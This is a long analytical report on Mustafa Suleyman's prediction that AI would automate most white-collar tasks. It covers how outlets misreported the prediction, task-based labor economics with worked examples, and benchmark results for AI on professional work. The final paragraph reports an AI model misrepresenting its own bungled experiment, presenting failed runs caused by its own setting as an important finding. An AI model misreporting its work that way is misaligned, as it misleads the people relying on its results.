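People in the industry have been just as imprecise. James Manyika, a Google executive, told Platformer that some people had predicted two years earlier that "50% of jobs would be wiped out" in two years. He said the two years had passed and offered to bet against anyone who made the same prediction again. He did not say whose prediction he meant, but if it was Amodei's, he had widened it from entry-level office jobs to all jobs and shortened the deadline, which made it much easier to dismiss.

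By the summer of 2026, reporters had begun grouping the same executives as people who had changed their minds. The clearest case is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event in May, he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off", according to Mousicos. Altman had really revised his view of how quickly AI would eliminate jobs.

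Amodei's change of mind is less certain. When Angelo's article reappeared in May, it had a new remark in brackets that Amodei had "recently changed his tune", and Mousicos counted him among those who had backtracked. Yet in November Ishtiaque reported Amodei's warning about half of entry-level jobs, and Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026), in IBTimes UK, reported it in milder terms. Either Amodei had returned to his earlier view, or outlets were presenting an old prediction as news. The second explanation is plausible because Ishtiaque's range of one to five years is the one Amodei gave in May 2025. If it is correct, the deadline is 18 months earlier than readers in November would have assumed.

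### The revival in May

On 16 May Fortune put Angelo's article about Suleyman's prediction at the top of its site again, with that day's date and the same headline as in February. Fortune wrote in a note at the end that "a version of this story" had appeared on 13 February.

Fortune had updated parts of the text. The "recent conversation" with the Financial Times was now one from "earlier this year", and the article gave new figures for layoffs. Other parts were unchanged from February. Angelo still compared Suleyman's warning with "the viral essay of the week", by the AI researcher Matt Shumer, which had gone viral three months earlier.

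Near the end of the new version, Angelo wrote that the three months since the interview "haven't aged his take well", because evidence was mounting that AI was "kind of a bust". The related articles that Fortune listed below were about companies failing to profit from AI and employees refusing to use it. They are evidence about adoption, but little evidence of what AI can do. Although Angelo now doubted the prediction, Fortune again gave all white-collar work 18 months in the headline.

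Readers who count eighteen months from 16 May 2026 will arrive at November 2027, three months after Suleyman's actual deadline. They can work out the right date from the text, but only if they read to the end.

The article drew a large audience the second time. Within a day it topped the list of trending stories that Fortune displays beside its other pages. One of those pages was *Microsoft* (2023), a commentary in which the Microsoft executive Spataro promised that AI "isn't about eliminating jobs or reducing headcount".

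On the day Fortune changed the date, the prediction also entered the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, under a title about the "imminent automation of white-collar jobs". The database distinguishes between incidents, in which AI has already caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. An automated system classed the prediction as a hazard to workers, with future job losses as the harm. The timing suggests that Fortune's article prompted the entry, but another report published that day may have done so instead.

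The entry's classification as a hazard depends on the claim about jobs, because a forecast that software will take over matching bank records is not obviously a hazard to anyone. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views, but a researcher counting the database's hazards would include this one and date it to May.

Michael Davis, a research fellow at the University of Technology Sydney, noticed the revival but could not explain it. Writing for UTS on 22 May, he compared it to the giant shark stories that tabloids like to run. The new date obscured how much time had already passed, and Davis calculated that the deadline was 9 to 15 months away.

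Davis, though a skeptic, still opened with the version in the headlines, telling readers that Suleyman had given them 12 to 18 months before AI completely absorbed their jobs. He later observed that the tasks Suleyman had in mind were "pretty prosaic", such as filling in spreadsheets and looking things up, and that even in Suleyman's account doctors would keep their jobs.

The Irish Examiner's reprint was part of the same revival. It was online by 1 June and includes Angelo's remark about the previous three months, so its editors must have worked from the May version. They removed "all" from the headline, which made it more accurate. They also removed the note about February, so the only clue to the prediction's age was in the text.

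### Reports of the June interview

When Suleyman told Patel on 8 June that he had meant tasks, most outlets reported it as a change of mind. Roth wrote in The Verge that he "walks back" his comments. That same week, Neowin published *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*, and the French site Clubic published *Le patron de l'IA chez Microsoft ne croit plus que l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), whose full headline says he no longer believes AI will steal your job. Punto Informatico's *Suleyman di Microsoft ritratta* says in Italian that he "retracts".

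All of these phrases imply that Suleyman once believed AI would replace workers, since saying he "no longer believes" it means that he used to. The headlines therefore reported his denial while treating what he was denying as fact. Neowin then stated it outright, writing that he had claimed in February that AI would replace office workers within 12 to 18 months. Its own headline about the February interview had been about OpenAI.

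Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* says that Suleyman's comment was "apparently misconstrued", which is hard to reconcile with "backtracks" in the headline. It does not say who misconstrued the comment. The same reporter, Kevin Okemwa, wrote the site's earlier report that white-collar jobs "could vanish".

Other outlets were more careful. CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction* has a headline like the others, but its text calls the June remarks "a correction of sorts" and separates what Suleyman had said from how people had taken it. The Indian site Telecom Live used a better verb, "clarifies", in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman clarifies months after warning*, since Suleyman had been unclear. Its reporter also correctly described the February prediction as one about "most white-collar tasks".

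Suleyman had softened his prediction about tasks a little, but these reports were about jobs. Few readers could have learned from them that he had not withdrawn that prediction, or that he had stopped giving a date for it.

Some of the June reports also understated Suleyman's prediction by describing augmentation rather than automation. Roth and Mousicos wrote that he expected AI to help workers complete tasks, and Neowin used the word "helpmate". But Suleyman had told Patel that the components of a role would "increasingly become digitized, automated", a passage Roth quotes. In February, outlets had instead reported his prediction about automating tasks as a prediction of job losses.

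The Verge's title for the podcast episode, *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* (2026), also overstated Suleyman's reassurance. He told Patel only that a role would not "necessarily" go away, and he expected AI to automate jobs eventually. The episode notes on the same page include a Financial Times link with "white-collar tasks" in its title. "Tasks" was the correct word, though it was disputed in the episode.

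### How far the outlets were at fault

The outlets can fairly defend reporting the prediction as a claim about jobs. Someone who hears that software will "fully" automate most of what she does at work will wonder what her employer still needs her for, and Suleyman didn't address that in the quotation everyone used. He had previously called AI a labor-replacing technology over the long term, so a reporter who looked through his earlier interviews would have found some support for the jobs claim. Patel, who had legal training and months to consider the wording, drew the same conclusion as the headline writers. Suleyman didn't correct that reading until almost four months after the interview, in answer to a question.

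This justifies asking about jobs, but not reporting that Suleyman had predicted their disappearance. Kobie wrote under a subheading that roles were at risk, and made clear that this was her own assessment of what he had said. Readers could then accept his forecast and reject her inference, or the other way round. Windows Central reported that he had told the Financial Times that AI would leave professionals "without work", so its readers could not separate his forecast from the inference about jobs.

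The Decoder's headline kept both "most" and "tasks" in 12 words, and Fortune's has 16, so lack of space was not the reason either. "All" is the hardest word to excuse in Fortune's headline, because Angelo wrote "most" in his third paragraph and Suleyman never said that AI would automate everything.

Fortune has since described the prediction accurately. Lichtenberg, reporting on Suleyman's appearance at the magazine's conference in December, wrote that Suleyman had expected in February that AI would automate "most tasks" that people do sitting at a computer. The words link to Angelo's article.

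## Economic theory: when automating tasks removes jobs

Suleyman appealed to labor economics in June when he told Patel that a role is made up of components. Labor economists describe jobs that way, and their models show that automating tasks can eliminate a job, but also that a job can survive the automation of most of its tasks. The outcome depends on factors he left out, above all how much more of a service people buy when its price falls.

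### The task-based account of work

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, whether mental or manual, and make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication. For example, a computer can add up a ledger, but the accountant still has to explain to a client why the total is a problem.

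Much of this change doesn't show up in job titles. In an earlier version of the paper, Autor and colleagues estimated that more than half of the shift in demand caused by computers came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

They divided tasks by whether a programmer could write down the rules. AI has moved that line. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that AI learns from examples, so it can pick up tasks that people do well without being able to say how. A forecast like Suleyman's can therefore include lawyers, even though earlier software automated little of their work.

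Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, worked out what automation does to the demand for labor as a whole. (Acemoglu is the economist whose 5 percent estimate Suleyman cited in October.) They describe three effects, which an accounting firm can illustrate:

- *Displacement:* software matches the bank records, so the firm needs fewer hours of human work for each client.
- *Higher productivity:* the firm's costs fall, it charges less, and it wins more clients, who also need the work that people still do.
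- *New tasks:* clients start asking accountants to audit their AI systems, which nobody did before.

Displacement reduces the demand for labor and the other two effects raise it, but these effects don't necessarily balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation always reduces the share of income that goes to workers, and that it can reduce the demand for labor even as it raises productivity. When they applied the model to the United States, they found that displacement had sped up over the previous three decades, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks had weakened, and that employment had grown more slowly as a result.

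### What "most tasks" can mean

Suleyman's "most of those tasks" could refer to most kinds of task, most hours of work or most of the value that the work has for customers. These can differ widely. Suppose an accountant divides a 40-hour week among ten tasks, with these invented figures:

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Hours | Share of the value to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small administrative tasks | 6 | 8 | 10% |
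| Bookkeeping, reports and tax returns | 3 | 26 | 40% |
| Advising clients | 1 | 6 | 50% |

If software takes over the six administrative tasks, it automates 60 percent of her tasks but only 20 percent of her hours and 10 percent of the value. If it takes over the bookkeeping, reports and tax returns instead, it automates 30 percent of her tasks but 65 percent of her hours.

Hours matter most for employment, because employers pay for hours. Suleyman could therefore be right about most kinds of task in 2027 with little effect on jobs, if those tasks take up few working hours. Value is the hardest to measure, because a client usually pays one bill for the whole service and may not know how much of it was for the advice.

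A claim about "most tasks" can also be true of the economy as a whole but false of nearly every job in it. James Manyika, the Google executive, co-wrote a McKinsey paper on automation and work about a decade ago. Casey Newton, interviewing him for Platformer, recalled its finding that around half of all tasks were automatable, but only about 10 percent of occupations were fully so. Manyika replied that the figure for tasks had since risen quickly, but the share of occupations in which AI could automate some 90 percent of the tasks was still under 10 percent. He said economists mostly disagreed about whether that share would be nearer 2 or 10 percent in the coming decade. He named no study for these newer figures, so they are rough.

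### A worked example

Suppose AI takes over 60 percent of an accountant's 40 hours of work, or 24 hours, and checking its work adds back 10 percent, or 4 hours. The same work now takes her 20 hours, so each unit of output, such as one client's monthly accounts, needs half as much labor as before. This fraction, *k*, is 0.5 here.

Whether half the accountants lose their jobs depends on how much accounting people buy. In the simplest case, labor is the firm's only cost, the AI is free, and competition forces the firm to pass on all its savings, so the price falls to *k* times what it was.

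The *elasticity of demand*, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If *e* is the same at every price, the quantity bought is multiplied by *k*^(−*e*). Employment depends on the quantity and on the labor that each unit needs, so it changes by the factor

*k* × *k*^(−*e*) = *k*^(1−*e*)

With *k* = 0.5 and 100 accountants to begin with, the results are:

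| Elasticity of demand | Accounting bought, compared with before | Accountants employed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 50 | −50% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 71 | −29% |
| 1 | 2.00 times | 100 | None |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 141 | +41% |

When the elasticity is one, the number of accountants stays the same, because customers spend the same total amount as before and, in this example, all of it goes to accountants' wages. Below one, customers spend less in total and jobs disappear, while above one they spend more and firms hire.

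The example also shows that AI can take over most of the work without most of the jobs disappearing. Even at an elasticity of zero, where customers buy no more accounting however cheap it gets, half of the accountants keep their jobs. For most of them to lose their jobs, AI would have to do more of the work or need less checking. If it needed no checking at all, *k* would be 0.4, and employment would fall by more than half only if the elasticity was below about 0.24. If AI took over only the six small administrative tasks in the earlier table, *k* would be 0.8, and employment would fall by 11 percent at an elasticity of 0.5.

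A smaller *k* makes the change in employment larger but does not turn a loss into a gain. The formula breaks down close to full automation. At an elasticity of 1.5, it implies that cutting the labor per unit to 1 percent of its original level would multiply employment by ten, and that employment would grow without limit as the labor per unit approached zero. But if accounting took no labor, nobody would be needed to do it, and customers would have all the accounting they could use long before that point.

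### Changing the assumptions

The three assumptions about costs and prices all favor workers, because they make the price fall as far as possible. If the price falls less, customers buy less extra accounting, but the firm still needs half as much labor per unit. Employment is then multiplied by *k* × *p*^(−*e*), where *p* is the new price as a fraction of the old one. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps *k* at 0.5.

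| Assumption | New price, as a fraction of the old | Change in employment if *e* = 1 | Elasticity needed to keep every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.50 | None | 1.0 |
| AI costs a tenth of the old price | 0.60 | −17% | 1.4 |
| Labor is only 60% of costs | 0.70 | −29% | 1.9 |
| Firms keep half of the savings | 0.75 | −33% | 2.4 |

Real firms pay rent, pay for software and try to keep some of their savings, so an elasticity of one is probably not enough to protect accountants' jobs. But firms have less reason to adopt AI if it is expensive, and when a firm keeps its savings as profit, its owners will spend the money on something else. That can create jobs, though mostly for people who are not accountants.

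Other changes to the example help workers. If AI makes the service better as well as cheaper, people will want more of it at any given price. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would have to want 41 percent more for all 100 accountants to keep their jobs. Falling demand for accountants could also lower their pay, which would make accounting cheaper still and save some of the jobs. A firm could shorten everyone's week instead of dismissing people, but Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that higher productivity does not automatically shorten hours and sometimes lengthens the working day.

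Demand usually responds less in the first year or two than it does later, because customers need time to find uses for a cheaper service. So the elasticity is likely to be lower over Suleyman's 18 months than over ten years. If firms cut their hours of human work as quickly as he predicted, the job losses would come early and any recovery later.

The elasticity is the hardest number to know. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains why it determines whether companies hire or lay off workers, but gives no figures for any profession. The elasticity probably varies within a profession. A company files its accounts once a year whatever the price, but it might ask for financial advice every week if advice were cheap. In law, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to create work by making lawsuits easier to file, as he argued in a July lecture,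 AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Manyika thinks demand for software is far from satisfied, but says the economy needs only a limited amount of some other things.

### Why the remaining tasks can gain value

The worked example assumes that automating one of an accountant's tasks has no effect on the rest. In many jobs, tasks depend on one another. For example, a tax return with one badly wrong section may be worth nothing to the client, even if the other nine are correct.

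The economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. David Autor later applied the idea to automation, arguing in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) that when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

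Gans and Goldfarb (2026) turned this into a model of AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks, and the more time she spends on a task, the better she does it. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, she can spend the freed time on the others, which they call the *focus* mechanism.

Suppose she has four essential tasks and spends 10 hours a week on each. If the quality of each task is 1, her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If software takes over two of the tasks and does them just as well, she has 20 hours for each of the other two. That doubles their quality, and her output is 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Even if the software did its two tasks only half as well as she had, her output would still be 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1.

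In general, with *n* tasks, *h* hours and a productivity of *a* per hour, output without automation is (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If machines do *m* of the tasks at quality *θ*, output becomes *θ*^*m* × (*ah*/(*n*−*m*))^(*n*−*m*). Automation raises output when the second expression is larger.

These gains are large because of the assumption that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. That is realistic for a lawyer who has been rushing her trial preparation, but not for an accountant who already reviews the accounts thoroughly. If extra time stops helping after the first few hours, the focus mechanism gives a worker little protection.

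High exposure to automation can benefit workers when their tasks depend on one another. Most exposure measures add up tasks as though they were separate, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures overstate displacement when tasks are interdependent. If some of a worker's tasks are automated and the remaining ones limit the quality of the whole service, that worker may become more valuable and earn more.

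However, employment can fall even when pay per worker rises. If each lawyer handles far more cases but clients do not bring many more, firms need fewer lawyers, as in the worked example.

The protection can also end suddenly. Imas compares two jobs in which automating one more task would cost a firm $10 million. In one, workers would still have 19 other tasks, so the firm would have to keep paying them. In the other, the task is the last one left, so automating it would save the firm the workers' entire wages. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs with only a few tasks, and Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants.

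A reader's comment under the article uses this reasoning to argue that office workers are at risk. Once firms elsewhere have automated 19 of a job's 20 tasks, that job also has only one task left, and the incentive to automate that task becomes very strong. The comment describes such workers as "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) reach a related result for sequences of steps in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. AI saves the most when it can do several neighboring steps without handing the work back to a person, so a small improvement at one step can make it worthwhile to automate a whole sequence. On either account, years of stable employment would be weak evidence that a job is safe.

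### Expertise, pay and the number of jobs

Which tasks software takes over also matters. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that, 40 years ago, looked equally likely to lose work to computers. Accounting clerks' wages have since risen by 39 percent, while their numbers have fallen by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 percent, while their numbers have risen by 175 percent.

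Their explanation is that software took over the easy parts of accounting clerks' work and the hard parts of inventory clerks' work. Accounting clerks no longer had to do filing and basic arithmetic, which left difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over tracking and price calculations, which had required training. Almost anyone could do the remaining counting and shelving, so more people took the jobs and pay fell.

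Two occupations are weak evidence, and the number of inventory clerks also rose for other reasons, including the growth of online shopping. But Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They estimated how much expertise each task required by how specialized the words describing it were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a statistical measure of how much occupations differ, its wages rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to fall.

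Suleyman's reassurance in June was that AI would take over administrative work and leave people the parts that need judgment. That is roughly what happened to accounting clerks, whose work became more skilled and better paid, but a third of the jobs disappeared. In December he said AI systems will have great judgment themselves. In that case, the outcome may be closer to that of inventory clerks, with more people able to do the remaining work and lower pay.

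Workers in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann point out in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that when AI takes over one task, the remaining tasks become more important, so the effect on a worker's wages depends on all of her skills. An accountant who is good with clients might earn more after AI takes over the bookkeeping, while a colleague whose main strength was careful bookkeeping might earn less.

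### The bank tellers

People who expect jobs to survive AI often cite bank tellers. In his July lecture, Narayanan described how automatic teller machines (ATMs) made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The new branches still needed people for work the machines could not do, and the number of tellers grew.

According to the economist James Bessen, whose work Gans cites, the average urban bank branch in the United States needed about 20 tellers in the late 1980s and about 13 in 2004. ATMs had cut the labor per branch by about a third, but the total number of tellers did not fall by that much, because the country had many more branches.

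ATMs were only part of the reason banks opened more branches. Over the same period, American states and then Congress relaxed the rules on where banks could open them, so banks would probably have opened many of the new branches without ATMs. The example therefore overstates how much extra demand automation alone created.

The growth also ended. The United States had close to 600,000 tellers shortly before the 2008 financial crisis and about 350,000 by 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers had begun to bank online and on their phones, and banks were closing branches. ATMs took over one of a teller's tasks, but customers still came into the branch for the others. With banking apps, many no longer had a reason to come in.

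The full history of bank tellers supports neither side completely. Teller jobs grew for decades after a machine took over the occupation's best-known task, then fell by about two-fifths when another technology removed much of the need for the rest. Manyika is right that tellers today do very different work from tellers in 1970, but the number of tellers is a separate question. The decline took about 15 years, which is fast for an occupation but very slow compared with Suleyman's 18 months.

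### The parts of a job that forecasts miss

The argument so far depends on being able to list a job's tasks. Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, doubts that forecasters know what belongs on the list. In a column that appeared in The Straits Times as *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026) and in Arabic as *اجتماع واحد يومياً يبقي الروبوتات بعيداً* (2026), she called Suleyman's prediction "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful". She thought it showed how little people understand about each other's work. Lawyers, for example, go to court, and project managers visit sites. In surveys, people often say AI could replace many jobs but not their own.

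O'Connor's main example is meetings. She cites a study of employees in Norway, which found that meetings take up 12 percent of working hours and 14 percent of the wage bill. Most of the meetings were for planning, solving problems, sharing information and coordinating projects. Firms with higher revenues and wages devoted more resources to them. She doubts that AI agents could replace this work, because it involves persuading people and drawing on knowledge that nobody has written down.

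The Norwegian figures support her argument less than she suggests. If meetings take up 12 percent of people's time and AI automated the other 88 percent, *k* would be 0.12, and about two-thirds of the jobs would disappear even with an elasticity of 0.5. Successful firms may also hold more meetings because they are large and complicated, rather than because meetings make them successful. Suleyman was also talking about work done at a computer, which excludes work in courtrooms and on building sites but includes video calls.

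Narayanan's version of the argument is harder to answer. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Narayanan asked whether you could divide your own job into well-defined tasks such that automating each one would automate the job. He suspected that most people would say no, yet find the idea plausible for jobs they know less well. His example was radiology. As far as he could tell, radiologists no longer beat AI at any identified task, but their numbers were growing. He concluded that the model of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete.

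Radiology does not quite prove this. Hospitals may need more radiologists because cheaper scans have increased demand, or because the law requires a doctor to sign the report, and both explanations fit the task-based model. But if Narayanan is right that no list of tasks is complete, there is no definite total of which AI could automate "most". Suleyman could find nearly all the tasks on a list automated while the people doing the job were still busy with work that nobody had listed.

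In his July lecture, Narayanan tried to identify those things in software engineering. He divided the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. He put the coding at about a third of the total and said AI was compressing only that part. If he is right, AI that did all the coding instantly would leave *k* at two-thirds. Each engineer could then produce 50% more, a large gain but far less than a tenfold increase.

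### Fewer jobs from the same remaining tasks

O'Connor and Narayanan both show that AI will leave some work for people, but some of the people who do that work today could still lose their jobs. In May, Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, who quotes him, points out that the remaining work might expand to fill the day, or there might be less work and fewer people doing it.

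Suppose ten accountants each have four hours a week of work that AI cannot do, which adds up to one 40-hour job. Their employer could give all of that work to one of them and dismiss the other nine, even though AI had not fully automated anyone's job. This is the best reply to the claim that the last few tasks protect the worker, because the employer still needs those tasks done but can combine them into fewer jobs.

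How easily a firm can regroup tasks depends on why they were grouped together. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest of the job. Princeton BCF's notes on a talk by Garicano list three reasons tasks can be hard to separate: people have to coordinate closely, doing one task teaches them something they need for another, or an employer can judge only the combined result. For example, what an accountant learns from preparing a client's accounts for years improves her advice. Matching bank records to a ledger has fewer such links to other tasks, so a firm can hand it to software without losing much.

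So nine of the ten accountants might keep their jobs if each advised clients whom only she knew well. They would be much more likely to lose their jobs if they spent their remaining four hours checking AI output, because one person could do that for all the clients.

In Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), one possible result is that the top job survives while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. In a law firm, the partner might keep her job and review drafts from AI instead of from a junior lawyer. Someone who looked only at partners would conclude that AI helps lawyers and would miss the loss of junior jobs.

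New tasks may not make up for the losses either. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks create work for people because people are better suited to them than machines. That was usually true when machines were built for one purpose, but general-purpose AI might learn a new task as quickly as people do. The task would then add to output without adding many jobs. Narayanan partly concedes this. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough, and people will keep the loosely defined work in between, such as figuring out what to do next. But new work tends to become better defined as people get used to it. For example, auditing AI systems may need a great deal of judgment in the first year but be reduced to a checklist by the fifth.

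Autor and Thompson are confident that new kinds of expertise will appear, but not that they will appear quickly enough or go to the people who need them. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers. Manyika cites encouraging research by Autor and others that more than 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1945, but that change took some 80 years.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy that eventually becomes fully automated. In the model, the share of tasks done by people shrinks only slowly in the long run, but wages still stagnate while output grows explosively.

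A firm can regroup its accountants' remaining tasks into fewer jobs by not replacing the next few who leave. A new occupation takes longer to develop because it needs customers and trained workers. Job losses could therefore come years before the new jobs, even if the new jobs eventually outnumbered the lost ones.

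## Tests of AI on professional tasks

By late 2026, AI could often match a professional on a self-contained piece of computer work, such as a report or a spreadsheet. It still failed most whole projects, and in most tests it was not reliable enough to work unchecked. These results concern the first of the four steps from capability to job loss, and they support Suleyman's claim of "human-level performance" much better than his claim that tasks would be "fully automated".

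### Single pieces of work and whole projects

Two tests introduced in the autumn of 2025 gave very different results. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, accountants and project managers. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that the best model scored 47.6 percent. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, has 240 freelance projects. The best model scored 2.5 percent on these, according to Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Remote Labor Index*.

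| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the tasks | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Freelancers on the website Upwork, from their own past work |
| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 11.5 hours (median), 28.9 hours (mean) |
| Who graded the work | Experts in the same occupation, who did not know which work was AI's | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote |
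| Pass standard | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work, so that a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, won or tied against professionals 47.6 percent of the time. That figure comes from a subset of 220 tasks and does not show how well AI did in any one profession. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's own models had risen roughly in a straight line, so today's models are very likely above 50 percent. By that standard, AI would already match professionals on most of these tasks. However, the grading is partly a matter of taste, since two experts who graded the same work agreed only 71 percent of the time.

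Anthropic's Fable 5 has raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index to 15.8 percent, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported in July that an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing.

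Some of the increase came from changes to the test. The evaluators gave the newer models better tools and added a second AI agent that criticized each piece of work before the first agent submitted it. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, while the median project had originally cost $200.

Even so, the trend supports Suleyman's prediction. If the score kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach about 35 percent by August 2027. If it kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would pass 50 percent around the end of 2026. A few scores over nine months are not enough to tell which path is more likely. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so 15.8 percent probably understates what AI can do now.

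The kind of work partly explains the gap between the two tests. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index has a lot of 3D modeling, animation and architecture, which involve graphical programs that AI still operates clumsily. Pass standards do not explain the gap, because they are similar in both tests. Length does not explain it either, because models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer.

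A freelance project also has to succeed as a whole. If a project has eight parts and AI does each one acceptably 80 percent of the time, it will get all eight right in about 17 percent of projects (0.8^8), assuming the failures are independent. Grading the parts separately would give the same work a score of 80 percent. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists failures of this kind from the first round. More than a third of the failed projects were incomplete, and about one in seven was inconsistent, as when a house's design changed from one view to the next.

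GDPval is a closer test of Suleyman's prediction than the Remote Labor Index, because he was talking about tasks and a freelance project combines several. A low score on the Remote Labor Index is therefore compatible with the claim about tasks, but it makes the claim about jobs less plausible, since most jobs are harder to complete from start to finish than a project with a written brief.

### Law, accounting, project management and marketing

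The tests cover Suleyman's four professions unevenly. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, built a test called APEX-Agents that covers law, consulting and banking. Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks* reports that AI agents completed fewer than 25 percent of the test's tasks on the first try and 40 percent when they had eight tries. The 40 percent figure overstates how useful the agents would be to a law firm, because a lawyer would have to read up to eight drafts to find out whether any was right.

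These agents were older than the models that lead now. BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace* explains that the test is also designed to be harder than GDPval, because it requires sustained work in a few highly paid professions. The article suggests that a model that reliably answered the legal questions could replace many lawyers. This leaves out the rest of a lawyer's job, but such a model would certainly take over much of the computer work.

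A newer test, GDPx, covers 11 fields, including legal work and finance. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it in November 2026 with 206 tasks, which it made with 14 specialized data companies. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first. A ranking shows which model a law firm should try, but not how much of the firm's work the model can do. The article also notes that many tasks are not worth the price of the most capable models. A firm might therefore leave a task to a person or a cheaper model even if a more capable model could pass a test on it.

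The evidence on accounting is less direct. Mercor's test covers banking and GDPx covers finance, but valuing a company takes different skills from reconciling its ledger. GDPval includes accountants, and some of its experts came from firms such as PwC, but its headline score averages the results for accountants with those for 43 other occupations.

For project management, the most relevant test is AA-Briefcase, by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It simulates projects lasting several weeks, with information scattered across thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and other files, the sort of material a project manager spends much of the week piecing together. Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met even half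 of the criteria.

Requiring a plan to meet every criterion is strict, and a manager might be happy to use one that met 19 of 20. But it is the right standard for full automation if the missing item matters and nobody will check for it.

One marketing project in the Remote Labor Index was to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, using a recorded voiceover. The newer models produced smoother animation that fitted the audio better, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not have accepted even Fable 5's version as finished. AI could already make logos and simple advertising images in 2025. The index leaves out work whose results take months to appear, such as search engine optimization, so it cannot test whether AI's marketing would sell anything.

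Suleyman's milder examples in June involved routine administration, where AI does better. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest the prediction is closest to coming true for tasks that need the least judgment.

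### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether AI could do the work of its own staff. The tasks include data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Employees graded the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026, none of six models met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the criteria on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent.

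A score of 65 percent does not mean that AI could do 65 percent of the work alone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a manager would have either rejected each output or sent it back for revision. The criteria that models meet may also be the easy ones.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and would have had to check the experiment's setup to find the mistake.

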